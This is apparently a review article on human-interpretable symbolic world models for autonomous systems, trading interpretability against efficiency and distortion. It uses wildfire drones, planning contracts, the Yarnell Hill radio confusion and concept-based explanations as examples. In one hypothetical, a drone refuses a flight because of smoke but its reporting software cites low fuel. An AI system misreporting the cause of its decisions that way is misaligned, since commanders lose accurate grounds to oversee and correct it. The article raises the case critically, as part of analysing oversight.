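# Human-interpretable symbolic world models for autonomous systems: the trade-off between interpretability, efficiency and distortion

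## Symbols, world models, and what a shared vocabulary costs

A human-interpretable symbolic world model is a description of the surroundings that an autonomous system, such as a firefighting drone or a household robot, keeps in discrete labels that people can read. Alongside its raw sensor values the system stores statements like "the door is open" or "drone 1 has fuel", and from these it works out what will happen next and what to do. People who work with such a machine can then give it goals, check its plans and correct it in words they already use. But the labels also have to suit the machine, which must store them and compute with them, and they have to keep what matters in the sensor readings. A vocabulary that is good for one of these purposes can be poor for another. Speranzon, Debrunner and colleagues, in *Challenge Problems in Developing a Neuro-Symbolic OODA Loop* (2023), asked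 for more research on this balance between human interpretability, efficiency and distortion. (Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols; an OODA loop is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.)

### World models and latent states

A world model is a system's internal description of its surroundings, which the system uses to predict what happens next and to plan. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that researchers apply the term loosely, to video predictors and even to predictive structures inside large control networks. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) emphasize prediction. Their world model takes a machine's past observations and actions, usually along with a sequence of possible actions, and predicts how the task-relevant parts of the environment will change. It does not have to reconstruct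 the scene. The predicted quantity may be pixels, positions of objects, a learned vector of numbers, or symbols.

Deep Visual Foresight, one of the early robot systems that Wang and colleagues trace, chose actions by predicting the images that would follow from them. A later system, PlaNet, instead predicted a latent state, a learned vector of unlabeled numbers that a neural network uses to describe the world. PlaNet could plan without turning each predicted vector back into an image. MuZero, which combines a learned model with a search through possible moves, does not reconstruct its observations at all. Machines can therefore make good decisions using descriptions that people cannot read, so the case for symbols must rest on something other than machines needing them to act.

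### Symbols, predicates and ontologies

A symbol is a discrete label that stands for many sensor readings. The symbol "door open" covers a door open at forty degrees or ninety, in daylight or at night. A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of one or more things.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) illustrates the use of predicates with a robot that is asked to bring the red book on the table to the sofa. The planner ignores everything in the room except the book, the table and the sofa, and uses predicates for where the book is and whether the robot is holding it. Each action has preconditions and effects. Picking up the book requires a free gripper and a book within reach, and afterwards the robot is holding the book and the book is no longer on the table. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's effects satisfy the next action's preconditions: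 approach the table, pick up the book, approach the sofa, put the book down. If the person adds a vase to the request, the same action descriptions still work, so nobody has to write a new procedure.

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a predicate as a name, a list of arguments, and a classifier, which is a function that takes the current state and returns true or false. For example, Holding(spot, apple) is true when Spot, a walking robot made by Boston Dynamics, has the apple in its gripper. The name is for human readers, while the planner uses only what the classifier returns, and the definition doesn't require the name to match what the classifier tests.

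Grounding maps a symbol to the sensor readings it applies to, and for a predicate, a classifier does this. The planning literature also uses the word differently. *ViPlan* (2025), a test of visual planning, calls a predicate "grounded" once a particular object has replaced its variable, as when "holding something movable" becomes "holding the bowl". Only then can the predicate be true or false. A planner may have a predicate that is grounded in this sense but no reliable way to tell from a camera image whether it is true.

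Symbols can come from the machine or from people. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) presents a system that learns a set of true-or-false predicates from images, trains a classifier to identify which ones hold in new images, and searches for the shortest series of actions from a start image to a goal image. Athalye and colleagues combine the two approaches. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, proposes predicates in ordinary words from a demonstration, such as NoObjectsOnTop for a table. An optimisation procedure then keeps the small subset that makes planning efficient.

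People can also define the vocabulary before the system collects any sensor data. An ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things that can exist in a domain and the relations they may have to one another. For example, a fire engine is a vehicle, a vehicle can be at a location, and a location cannot carry a hose. Symbols get further meaning from the mission's goals, procedures, rules and chain of command, which is called mission semantics. Speranzon and colleagues stress that these influences work downwards, from the task to the symbols, while learning from sensor data works upwards. The two processes may or may not produce compatible symbols.

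### Why symbols lose information

Turning readings into symbols is a form of vector quantization. For example, if each reading of a patch of ground consists of a temperature and a brightness, every reading is a point on a plane. A designer or an algorithm places a limited number of reference points on that plane and replaces each reading with the nearest one. Readings that share a reference point can then no longer be told apart. Speranzon and colleagues note that a mapping from a continuous space to a discrete one is necessarily lossy. Shannon explained why in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948): a continuous quantity can take infinitely many values, so an exact record of it would need infinitely many binary digits. A digital sensor has already done some rounding. A thermometer with sixteen-bit output distinguishes 65,536 temperatures, and a symbol that records only "hot" or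 "not hot" keeps at most one bit of that information.

Reasoning cannot recover information that was discarded when a situation was reduced to a symbol. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a traffic light, which compresses positions, speeds, weather and drivers' intentions into red, yellow or green. A driver can act on the light instantly because it leaves out nearly everything. But when two different situations receive the same symbol, reasoning from that symbol cannot tell them apart, so a logically perfect inference can still fail on the road.

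### Measuring cost and error

Information theory supplies units for all this. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits it takes to state its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each value. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely, so a fair coin has 1 bit and a choice among four equal options has 2. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

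I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The term H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known.

Let X be the full observation and X̃ the symbol that replaces it. The rate is the amount of information the symbol carries about the observation, measured in bits by the mutual information I(X; X̃). If the same observation always receives the same symbol, the rate equals the entropy of the symbol. The distortion is the average severity of the errors that come from acting on the symbol instead of the full observation. Computing it requires a function d(x, x̃) that measures how bad it is to use symbol x̃ when the observation is x. Shannon thought of this function as how undesirable the substitution is, and one of his examples for speech was the share of words that a listener gets wrong.

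The rate-distortion function joins the two quantities:

R(D) = min I(X; X̃), over all codes whose average distortion is at most D

R(D) is the smallest number of bits with which any code, whatever its symbols, can keep the average distortion at or below D. It never rises as D grows, because a code that meets a strict limit on distortion also meets a looser one.

Someone must supply d, and Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, saw in this the main weakness of the theory. To choose a distortion function is to choose which features of the signal count, and often nobody knows how to write that choice down. They replaced it with a second variable Y, the thing the description should be informative about, and asked for the code that solves

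min I(X; X̃) − β I(X̃; Y)

The first term penalizes every bit the symbol retains about the observation. The second rewards every bit it retains about Y, and β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At β = 0 the best code assigns every observation the same symbol; as β grows, the code becomes more detailed. A distortion measure follows from this objective. Giving two observations the same symbol causes little distortion if they lead to nearly the same prediction about Y, and none if the predictions are identical.

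How good a compression is depends on Y. A written transcript of recorded speech has an entropy orders of magnitude below that of the sound wave and keeps all the words, so it is an excellent compression if Y is the words but a bad one if Y is the speaker's identity. With the information bottleneck, the designer does not have to set a penalty for each error separately, but still has to say what the description is for, and the method assumes that the joint statistics of X and Y are available.

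### A patch of ground

A small example shows the drawbacks a human word can have. A patch of ground is bare, grassy, smouldering or flaming, each with probability 1/4, so identifying its state takes 2 bits.

A drone that drops water only needs to distinguish whether the patch is burning. It can use one symbol for smouldering and flaming and another for bare and grassy. The two symbols are equally likely, so they convey 1 bit, and they make this distinction without error.

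The ground crew uses a different word. NWCG's *safety zone*, as the National Wildfire Coordinating Group in the United States defines it, is an area cleared of flammable materials that crews use for escape if fire outflanks their line or makes it unsafe. A real one must also be big enough and close at hand, but let bare ground stand for it. Grass does not qualify, burning or not. If "safety zone" and "not a safety zone" are the only symbols, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the description costs 0.81 bits, which is less than the drone's own pair of symbols. (To get an average below one bit per patch, a code has to pack many patches together.)

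The drone now misjudges a quarter of all patches. It can infer from the label "safety zone" that nothing is burning, but a patch labelled "not a safety zone" is equally likely to be grassy, smouldering or flaming. Its best guess is then "burning", which is wrong whenever the patch is unburnt grass.

The vocabulary needs three symbols to serve both parties, for bare, grassy and burning ground. Their probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so encoding a symbol takes at least 1.5 bits on average. A code that uses 0 for burning, 10 for bare and 11 for grassy achieves this minimum.

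| Vocabulary | Bits per patch | Wrong about burning | Wrong about safety zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning / not burning | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| Safety zone / not a safety zone | 0.81 | 25% | 0% |
| Bare / grassy / burning | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| All four states | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Compared with the drone's private vocabulary, matching the crew's means either using half a bit more per patch or accepting a 25% error rate about fire. The crew's word is also inefficient at that error rate. It uses 0.81 bits, of which only 0.31 concern burning, while R(D) for a 25% error rate is 0.19 bits. But a code that approaches 0.19 bits would be a label that is right about fire three times in four and otherwise follows no feature of the ground, so no crew would adopt it.

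The bottleneck objective leads to the same conclusion. With "burning or not" as Y, the crew's pair of symbols is not the best choice at any value of β. Below β = 1, conveying nothing is best, and above it, the drone's pair is best. If Y includes both questions, the three-symbol vocabulary is best once β exceeds 1. Neither R(D) nor the bottleneck has a term for whether people have words for the resulting symbols, so this affects the result only if someone includes it in Y or adds it as a constraint.

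Half a bit per patch adds up to about 62 kilobytes over a million patches, which hardly matters inside one computer but might on a weak radio link. The overhead grows when people make many distinctions that the machine's task does not require. Each additional true-or-false predicate can double the number of states a planner has to consider, so ten can multiply it by 1,024.

### Which errors count

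All these figures count only errors about burning. If the drone's job is to guide people out, the relevant question is whether a patch is a safety zone, and the ranking reverses. The crew's word now produces no errors and uses 0.81 bits. The drone's pair of symbols uses more bits and is useless for this purpose, because "not burning" leaves bare and grassy ground equally likely. Its 25% error rate is the same as always answering "not a safety zone" without any message.

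How heavily each error is weighted matters as much as the question. With the crew's word, all of the drone's mistakes about fire are false alarms over unburnt grass, so distortion is zero if only missed fires count. But distortion would also be zero, at a rate of zero bits, for a drone with no sensors that treats every patch as burning. This suggests that counting only missed fires is a flawed measure when water is scarce.

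Real ground is also not divided into equal quarters. Suppose that of every hundred patches, five are bare, 85 grassy, five smouldering and five flaming. The drone receives "not a safety zone" for 95 of them, and ten of those are burning. To make as few errors as possible, it should now assume that none is burning, which lowers its error rate from 25% to 10%. The crew's word has become less harmful by that measure, but all the errors are now missed fires, and the drone misses every fire. If a missed fire counts more than 8.5 times as much as a false alarm, the better policy is to treat all 95 patches as burning, and the drone douses 85 patches of healthy grass.

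Mathematics alone cannot settle the choice between these policies, because any distortion measure reflects a decision about the mission. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as d(x, x̂) = ℓ(f(x), f(x̂)), where x is the original state, x̂ is the state reconstructed from the message, f is the decision a machine takes on a given state, and ℓ is the loss from taking the wrong one. Standard measures, such as counting every wrong symbol as one error, ignore the task and treat all deviations alike. This formula makes the task explicit, but someone still has to choose f and ℓ. A claim that one vocabulary loses less than another means little unless those choices are stated.

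### Efficiency and interpretability are not single quantities

Efficiency is usually measured in bits, but engineers also use the word for computation and training data. *Embodied Multimedia* (2026) describes how the model V-JEPA 2 saves computation by predicting future features instead of drawing future images. Sun credits simple symbolic models with a similar advantage, since they take less memory and allow fast reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025), early latent models served partly to let machines learn from fewer trials, and Speranzon and colleagues expect explicit rules to reduce the number of training examples a network needs.

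The predicates of Athalye and colleagues are efficient in some ways but not in others. Their robot learned from fewer than fifteen demonstrations, and each predicate takes one bit to store and little computation to plan with. But to find out whether NoObjectsOnTop is true of a table, the system has to send images to a large vision-language model. The model can output "true", "false" or "unknown", and the method introduces some distortion by treating "unknown" as "false".

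A symbol is interpretable in a weak sense if it carries a word that people can read, and in a stronger sense if that word also means what the reader takes it to mean. The two senses are easy to confuse because a readable label looks like evidence of a shared meaning. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues for the stronger requirement, that a person who knows how the human concept changes should be able to anticipate how the machine's representation will change with it. Human match measures this as the extent to which a machine's symbol covers the same cases as the human word attached to it. The match depends on the person, since a fire crew and a passing hiker may understand "safe" differently, and the paper allows for this by tying interpretability to a particular person's vocabulary. It also grants that slight differences in meaning will seldom disturb communication.

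A readable label can differ dangerously from what its symbol encodes. If the drone's symbol for "not burning" is labeled "safety zone", the rate is still 1 bit and the drone still makes no mistakes about fire, so its distortion, by its own measure, does not increase. But half of the patches with that label are grass, and a crew that retreats to one of those would be standing on ground that can burn.

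A designer could also have the machine use one description to decide and another to report. Sun expects this split to become more common: as learned models become richer, machines will need explicit symbols less to compute, while people, whose memory and attention have not grown, will still need them to specify, check and regulate what machines do. The drone would use all four states to decide, but tell the crew only whether each patch is a "safety zone". This removes the drone's errors about fire without changing the crew's vocabulary. But it gives up some of the oversight that shared symbols were meant to provide because, as Sun acknowledges, such symbols need not mirror what the machine computes. The crew would know where the safety zones are, but could not tell from these reports why the drone had doused one patch that was "not a safety zone" and flown past another.

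## Wildland firefighting: why machines and crews need the same symbols

The question of how to balance interpretability, efficiency and distortion comes from a paper about fighting wildfires. Speranzon and colleagues, engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin, consider teams of people and autonomous machines that have to contain a large fire. Smoke hides the fire front, wind and vegetation make its course hard to predict, and the machines have to follow the same tactics as the crews. The paper describes what such a team would need and which parts engineers do not yet know how to build, but it reports no experiment. The idea is no longer remote. XPRIZE (2026), a foundation that runs prize contests, has named the awardees of an $11 million wildfire competition with a track for autonomous response.

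### Symbols around the loop

The paper follows the four steps of the OODA loop. In "observe", the system turns sensor data into symbols for objects, such as a flame front, a road or a fire engine. In "orient", it groups these objects and relates them to one another. This step needs symbols for predicting the fire from its present state, the fuel, the terrain and the weather. It also needs symbols for the risk to people and buildings.

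The "decide" step needs symbols for goals, tactics and plans. Speranzon and colleagues expect these to mirror the chain of command. The incident commander, who is in charge of the whole response, makes the strategic and tactical decisions, and symbols at lower levels stand for what each crew or machine will do to carry them out. In the "act" step, the system executes the plan while tracking the objects and other agents around it.

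The rules in a manual also determine part of what the sensors must look for. For example, a rule against working upslope of an active fire front applies at the "decide" step, but a system can follow it only if the "observe" step can recognize slopes and fire fronts.

### Why share the crew's vocabulary?

Speranzon and colleagues consider it highly desirable for the machines' symbols to match people's. They point out that manuals already describe firefighting tactics, that decisions pass down a hierarchy, and that machines must follow procedures for legal and ethical reasons. Some of these reasons support sharing more symbols than others do.

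Their example of a tactic is never to attack an aggressive fire at its head, the fastest-advancing edge. American guidance is less absolute. NWCG's *Attempting a Frontal Assault on a Fire* describes the tactic as potentially dangerous and lists questions to settle first, such as whether anyone has scouted the fire and whether the escape routes are adequate. Under NWCG's *Incident Response Pocket Guide (IRPG)* (2025), crews may attack the head with hand tools if the flames are one to four feet long. From four to eight feet, the fire is too intense for hand tools, though heavy equipment and water may work. Above eight feet, efforts to control the head are ineffective. Whether "never" is right therefore depends on what counts as "aggressive", and whoever programs the rule has to pick a threshold.

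Such a rule can constrain a machine only if something tests the rule's condition before the machine acts. A separate check between a learned controller and the motors could do this, and the controller itself could then work entirely in unnamed vectors. Following the manual requires shared symbols where the system authorizes an action, but not necessarily anywhere else.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, guidance on the US system for managing incidents, gives each person a single supervisor and has the incident commander set the objectives. The common terminology it requires covers organizational functions, resources and facilities, so a drone could comply without using the crew's symbols internally, by translating each order into its own terms and translating the results back.

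Crews and pilots already share words for the target and result of a water or retardant drop, and the crew can manage without the pilot's concepts for flying. Under NWCG's instructions for directing these drops, the crew describes the target as being at the head, heel or flank of the fire, then narrows down the location with landmarks and its position on the slope. The pilot chooses the flight path and the drop technique. Afterwards the crew reports whether the drop was early, late or on target.

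Refusing an order demands more than a report in familiar words, because the report must also give the actual cause of the decision. NWCG allows firefighters to turn down an assignment they consider unsafe, and asks them to document the refusal using criteria such as the standard firefighting orders. Suppose a drone refuses a flight because its camera cannot see through the smoke, but its reporting software gives low fuel as the reason. The commander would send a refuelled drone into the same smoke. Symbols used only at the interface do not guarantee that the reported reason is the actual one.

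The strongest argument for having shared symbols inside the machine is legal. After an accident, investigators need to establish whether a rule governed what the machine did. A log from a check that can block actions is better evidence than an explanation produced separately. But many existing procedures apply to people instead. NWCG requires a certified pilot for each drone. When drones drop incendiary spheres to start controlled burns, it also requires a dedicated supervisor, and the pilot cannot take on the supervisor's duties. A drone team can satisfy both rules whatever symbols its software uses.

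### Choosing symbols from below and from above

Speranzon and colleagues mainly argue that an algorithm compressing sensor data shapes the symbols from the bottom up, while the mission, ontologies and human readers shape them from the top down. These influences can conflict even over something as simple as flame length.

A system with only two symbols for four fires, with flames of 3, 5, 20 and 60 feet, has to group some of them together. A common way to compress such data is to minimize the total squared difference between each value and the average of its group. This puts the first three fires together and leaves the 60-foot fire on its own, with a total squared error of about 173. Grouping the 3-foot fire with the 5-foot fire and the 20-foot fire with the 60-foot fire gives an error of 802, so that split is not chosen.

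A crew would prefer the rejected split. NWCG's *Interpreting Expected Surface Fire Behavior* recommends direct attack, at the fire's edge, for flames up to eight feet long, and indirect attack, from a line built some distance away, for longer flames. The algorithm gives the fire with 20-foot flames the same symbol as two fires that crews can fight at the edge. It gives the fire with 60-foot flames the other symbol, although 20-foot and 60-foot flames both call for indirect attack.

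One remedy is to specify what the symbols are for, which a designer can do with the information bottleneck by making the recommended tactic the target variable Y. The resulting symbols may still not match the words that crews use. NWCG divides fires into six classes, from "very low" to "extreme", but recommends only three tactics for them: direct attack by hand for the lowest two classes, direct attack with equipment for "moderate", and indirect attack for the other three. If all six classes were equally likely, naming the class would take 2.58 bits and naming the tactic only 1.46. The additional information doesn't help crews choose a tactic, but it matters for other decisions. For example, the pocket guide advises crews to consider escaping when a fire is "extreme".

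Some symbols cannot come from sensor data. Commanders split a large fire into divisions, each with its own supervisor, and the boundaries between divisions are set by agreement. A camera could detect a ridge or road that a boundary might follow, but a machine has to get the boundary itself from the command structure.

### Utility and interpretability

Speranzon and colleagues use "abstraction" to mean the link between a symbol and the observations or other symbols it stands for. They set two minimum requirements for an abstraction, utility and interpretability. Utility means that people can combine abstractions, treat them as modules, and reuse them, ideally in other applications. Interpretability means that people can understand how the abstraction is defined from existing symbols and observations, and that it is easy to tell whether the abstraction applies in a given context.

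The last condition is hard to meet because a "safety zone", which the previous section treated as bare ground, depends on the fire as well as the ground. Under NWCG's guide, firefighters must keep a distance from the flames of at least four times the flame height. Firefighters at the center of a clearing with a 100-foot radius are therefore far enough from 25-foot flames, but 50-foot flames would require a 200-foot radius. These figures assume flat ground and no wind. A wind above 10 miles per hour or a slope steeper than 20% can more than double the necessary size.

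If a machine stored "safety zone" as a permanent property of a clearing, its use of the term would no longer match the crew's once the fire grew. A definition based on flame height, wind and slope is better on both of the paper's criteria, because a firefighter can check it and it works in grassland as well as in forest, but the machine has to keep estimating all three, possibly through smoke.

Neither requirement concerns bits or errors, and the paper leaves open how to weigh those against interpretability. It also points out that developers lack established measures of how much training data a richer set of rules would save, and how much performance would be lost. Both the data and the rules are expensive to produce, because someone must collect and label data about fires or turn manuals full of pictures and sketches into formal knowledge.

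### Two drones and a truth table

In the seminar talk *Integrating Neuro-Symbolic Approaches in Autonomous Systems*, Speranzon (2025) worked through a rescue near a wildfire. Two drones carrying medical kits search an area for groups of people in distress. Each drone detects a group but at first can measure only its direction, so the group's position is uncertain. An "error ellipse" on the map marks the region where the group probably is. Drone 1 works to shrink the ellipse for group 1 while drone 2 continues to search. Drone 2 then comes to help, drone 1 drops a kit, and both drones go on to group 2.

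The high-level state of the two drones consists of eleven true-or-false predicates for each, which take at most 22 bits to store in total, whereas a single coordinate often takes 32. Each drone can enter the area, search, reduce the position error, or drop a kit. Separate, lower layers of software calculate waypoints and velocities. This separation matters because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. With four actions each, two drones have 16 combinations, and ten drones have more than a million.

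Speranzon defines each action by a "behavioural contract", which consists of preconditions that must be true before the action and effects that will be true afterwards. The preconditions for "search" are that the drone is in the area and has fuel. Its only effect is that the drone is in the area.

By this description, searching never finds anyone, so the planner in the previous section, which chained the effects of one action to the preconditions of the next, would have no reason to choose it. The omission is understandable, since a search may fail and a plain contract cannot express "might find a group". The contract also leaves out fuel consumption. In PDDL, the planning language Speranzon used, anything an effect does not mention stays the same, so a drone that has fuel before the search still has it afterwards, however long the search lasts.

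Speranzon's system does not depend on the contract for such predictions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards which actions tend to work well. The network can learn that searching is useful even though the contract contains no such information. But a person who reads the contract learns only when the drone is allowed to search, not why it searches, because the network learned that part of the world model itself.

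### What the table leaves out

At two consecutive moments in the example, all 22 values are the same but the drones do different things. Each cell below gives the value for drone 1, then drone 2.

| | Both refine the position | Drone 1 drops the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the area | true / true | true / true |
| Fuel to search | true / true | true / true |
| Fuel to reach people | true / true | true / true |
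| Group 1 found | true / true | true / true |
| Group 2 found | false / true | false / true |
| Group 1 localized | true / true | true / true |
| Group 2 localized | false / false | false / false |
| At least one kit | true / true | true / true |
| At least three kits | false / false | false / false |
| Delivered to group 1 | false / false | false / false |
| Delivered to group 2 | false / false | false / false |
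| **Action:** reduce position error | true / true | false / true |
| **Action:** drop kit | false / false | true / false |

A fixed rule that used only these predicates would have to choose the same actions both times. The size of the error ellipse changes between the two moments, but no predicate records it. "Group 1 localized" is already true while both drones are still working out where the group is. The same thing happens later with group 2. A commander who read "localized" as "we know where to drop the kit" would not understand why the drones were waiting.

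The predicates in the table also omit the fire's position and the wind direction. The drones help group 1 first because it is closer to the flames, so that priority must come from somewhere else in the system, or from a person.

Less obviously, the predicates also lose the exact number of kits. A drone with "at least one kit" but not "at least three" has one or two. Drone 1 fits this description both before and after its first drop, so if a drop uses one kit, it started with two. Another drop would leave it empty, but nobody could predict that from the predicates alone. Adding the predicate "at least two kits" would fix this and require one more bit per drone.

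Even the word "found" is used inconsistently. After the delivery to group 1, "group 1 found" becomes false for both drones, as if it meant "found and still waiting for help". After the delivery to group 2, however, "group 2 found" remains true for drone 2. This may be a slip in the slides, but a ground team that took "group 1 found" to be literally false could search for people whose location was already known.

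These gaps don't make the compression a bad one. The talk includes no figures on how well the drones perform, and a designer could add a predicate for each gap. But each new predicate gives people a longer table to read and can double the number of states, which reduces the advantage of a small symbolic description.

### What contracts contribute to assurance

Assurance means giving regulators and users good evidence that a system will behave safely. Contracts help because the system can enforce them. In the usual method, called action masking, the neural network scores every action and the software ignores the scores of forbidden ones. Speranzon proposes "preemptive shielding", in which the software first checks the preconditions and gives the network only the permitted actions to score. This is slower because the network must run once for each permitted action, but few actions are permitted.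 A drone whose "has fuel" predicate is false therefore cannot begin a search, whatever the network has learned.

Speranzon and colleagues want evidence of four properties: intent, correctness, innocuity and operation. The search contract shows how far explicit symbols go towards each.

Intent means the specification captures what people want. Because the contract is short and readable, a reviewer can notice that it omits finding people. Correctness means the implementation meets the specification, so engineers could test whether the drone ever starts a search outside the area. Innocuity means the parts of the system that the specification does not require cause no unacceptable harm. The contract helps little here because it has no predicate for, say, a helicopter in the drone's path. Operation means the system can handle problems that arise in use, for example by monitoring its preconditions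 in flight and returning to base when one becomes false.

All these guarantees concern the symbols. If the fuel gauge is faulty, "has fuel" can be true of a drone with an empty tank, and the shield will let it take off. Speranzon and colleagues warn that learned symbols depend on the quality and relevance of the training data, and that mismatches between real objects and their representations leave a gap in assurance. A contract moves much of the burden of proof from the network's decisions to the grounding of its predicates. This is progress if the grounding is easier to test than the decisions, which is plausible for "has fuel" but less so for "distressed group found".

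### One word with two groundings

Grounding becomes harder when several components use the same symbol. Speranzon and colleagues note that different sensors, a partial view of the world, and abstractions built for different levels of accuracy can all produce inconsistent symbols. For example, the search contract has one predicate, "has fuel", while the rescue table distinguishes fuel to search from fuel to reach people. If the search software tests for fuel to search but the delivery software assumes there is fuel to reach people, the drone can run out on its way to a group even though both programs work as designed.

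People's vocabularies contain such conflicts too. In the pocket guide, "high" fire behaviour means flames of 8 to 11 feet, but on NWCG's web page it means 8 to 12. A fire with flames of 11.5 feet is therefore "very high" in the guide and "high" on the web page. This conflict does little harm, because the tactical advice for the two classes is nearly the same.

A misunderstanding about places can be fatal. On June 30, 2013, nineteen members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a specialist firefighting crew, died in the Yarnell Hill Fire in Arizona. In the *Yarnell Hill Serious Accident Investigation Report* (2013), Karels and Dudley reconstruct the radio traffic. That afternoon the crew had reported being "in the black", on burned ground, where firefighters are relatively safe. When a supervisor with the crew said they were moving along their escape route, the leader of another crew asked whether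 they were in the black. The supervisor said yes and mentioned going towards "the ranch". The other leader took this to mean a ranch to the northeast, which the crew could reach over burned ground.

At about four o'clock, the crew of a supervising aircraft heard talk of a safety zone and asked whether to call a time out. An operations chief replied that Granite Mountain was in a good place. The supervisor then radioed that they were going down the escape route to their safety zone, and when the aircraft crew asked if everything was okay, the supervisor said they were just moving. At 4:37 the supervisor calmly radioed the aircraft about where to drop retardant. Two minutes later, a distorted call reported that the Granite Mountain crew was in front of the flames. The aircraft crew caught only fragments and, believing Granite Mountain was safe, did not suspect that the call came from them.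 The supervisor got through only after several more calls, and reported that the fire had cut off their escape route and that they were preparing to shelter in the brush.

Everyone on the radio knew what "escape route" and "safety zone" meant, but they disagreed, without realizing it, about which pieces of ground the words referred to. Asking for confirmation in the same words did not reveal the difference. A drone with a perfect definition of "safety zone" could cause the same misunderstanding if it transmitted only the label. Coordinates take more bits to send than the label, but the listeners could have checked them against their own maps.

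## Explaining an opaque agent in its user's own concepts

A drone that plans with vectors people can't interpret may still have to tell its commander why it refused a flight. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that a system should explain itself and take advice in symbols its users already understand, however it reasons internally. They leave open whether the machine also needs symbols for its own reasoning. An earlier experiment by the same group, at Arizona State University, shows how a system can produce such explanations and how far users can rely on them.

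### Why the interface needs human symbols

Without shared symbols, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images, videos and motion trajectories. Kambhampati and colleagues consider the first option a poor way for people to design their own future. They object to relying on raw data because of the mental load. To teach a robot to avoid wet floors by example alone, a person might have to compare many recorded runs and hope that the robot learns about the floor and not the lighting, whereas stating the rule takes a few seconds. The paper suggests that this load may be why people developed language. People even coin terms for skills they learn mostly by practice, such as the "pick and roll" in basketball.

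Symbols that a machine develops for its own efficiency would not solve the problem, because there is little reason to expect them to match human ones. The drone that divided ground into "burning" and "not burning" had an efficient vocabulary but could not express "safety zone". Codes that agents invent to communicate with each other can be just as hard for people to use.

Kambhampati and colleagues use three models to describe the interaction between a human and an agent. The first is the agent's own model, which drives its decisions. The second covers the human's abilities, preferences and goals. The third represents what the human expects of the agent, and it determines which orders the human gives. If a commander believes that a drone can see through smoke, its refusal to fly into smoke looks like a fault. A useful explanation corrects that belief, so it has to use terms in which the commander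 already thinks about drones.

### Finding a missing precondition

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers questions of the form "why this plan and not that one?" The agent presents a plan, and the user proposes a different one, called a foil. The system then runs the foil in the agent's own model of the task. The model can be a neural network or a simulator, as long as the system can sample outcomes from it. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the agent can adopt it. If the foil fails or has a higher cost, the system has to explain why.

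One example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character climbs and jumps between platforms. The agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The model shows that this move fails, but a replay might not make the reason clear. The system should explain that "move left" has the precondition "no skull on the left", which is false at that point.

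The user supplies the concepts for the explanation, and each is a predicate with a classifier trained on examples of states where it is true and where it is false. The system first lists every concept that is false in the state where the move failed, since any of these could be the missing precondition. It then takes random walks from states near the plan and the foil, looking for states where the same move succeeds. If a listed concept is false in one of those states, the move does not need it, so the system removes it from the list.

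Suppose the list of possible preconditions for moving left contains "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". If the agent successfully moves left across open floor without the key, the system eliminates the first two. The third remains because it is true whenever the move succeeds. The system reports only one missing precondition even if there are several, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers.

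If the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for a lower bound on the foil's cost. In a version of the game with an added "attack" action, the user might suggest attacking the skull. The system finds the lowest-cost attack it has sampled with a skull on the left. If that attack costs 500 and the agent's whole plan costs 20, the system only needs to tell the user that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. The search begins with one concept per step of the foil and allows more only if the resulting bounds do not exceed the plan's cost in total.

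### Calculating confidence

Because the system samples only some states, an irrelevant concept can survive by chance. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a probability for each candidate explanation. With a perfect classifier, each successful action in a state where the concept is true updates the probability as follows:

new confidence = q / (q + (1 − q)p)

Here q is the previous confidence that the concept is a precondition, and p is the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. A real precondition is true every time the action succeeds, whereas the method assumes that an irrelevant concept is true in only a share p of successes. If a rare concept is true whenever the action succeeds, that is therefore strong evidence that it is a precondition. Starting from q = 0.5, confidence in a concept that is true in 20% of states rises to 0.83 after a single success, while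 confidence in one that is true in 99.95% of states rises to only 0.51 after a hundred.

Classifiers make mistakes, so the system also accounts for their error rates. When a concept appears false during a successful action, the system lowers the concept's probability and drops it only if that probability falls below 0.01.

The calculation's accuracy depends on its assumptions. The experiments treated concepts as independent, although many of those supplied by users were correlated or described the same thing. If two concepts are always true together, no number of samples can show which one the action needs. Another assumption is that irrelevant concepts are equally common in states where an action succeeds and in states overall. When the researchers checked this, the frequencies differed by at most 0.018 in one of their games. The corresponding assumption about costs was less accurate, with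 differences of up to 0.11.

### Results in two games

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers wrote ten concepts for each of two screens and added the negation of each. The classifiers were 99.7% accurate on average. The system identified the correct precondition for all four foils, but its confidence was only about 0.5 for the three on the first screen and 0.86 for the fourth. Preconditions such as "not on the rope" are true in most states, so seeing them during a successful move is weak evidence that the move requires them. With a 90% confidence threshold, the system would have withheld all four explanations.

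The other game was Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, each push had a cost of 10 instead of 1 unless the player had first turned on a switch. In another, pushing from certain pink cells had a cost of 10. Thirteen graduate students played these games and described the concepts they considered relevant. They supplied 25 concepts for the switch game and 38 for the pink-cell game, of which the researchers used 18 and 32. The system again found the correct explanations, this time with an average confidence above 0.99.

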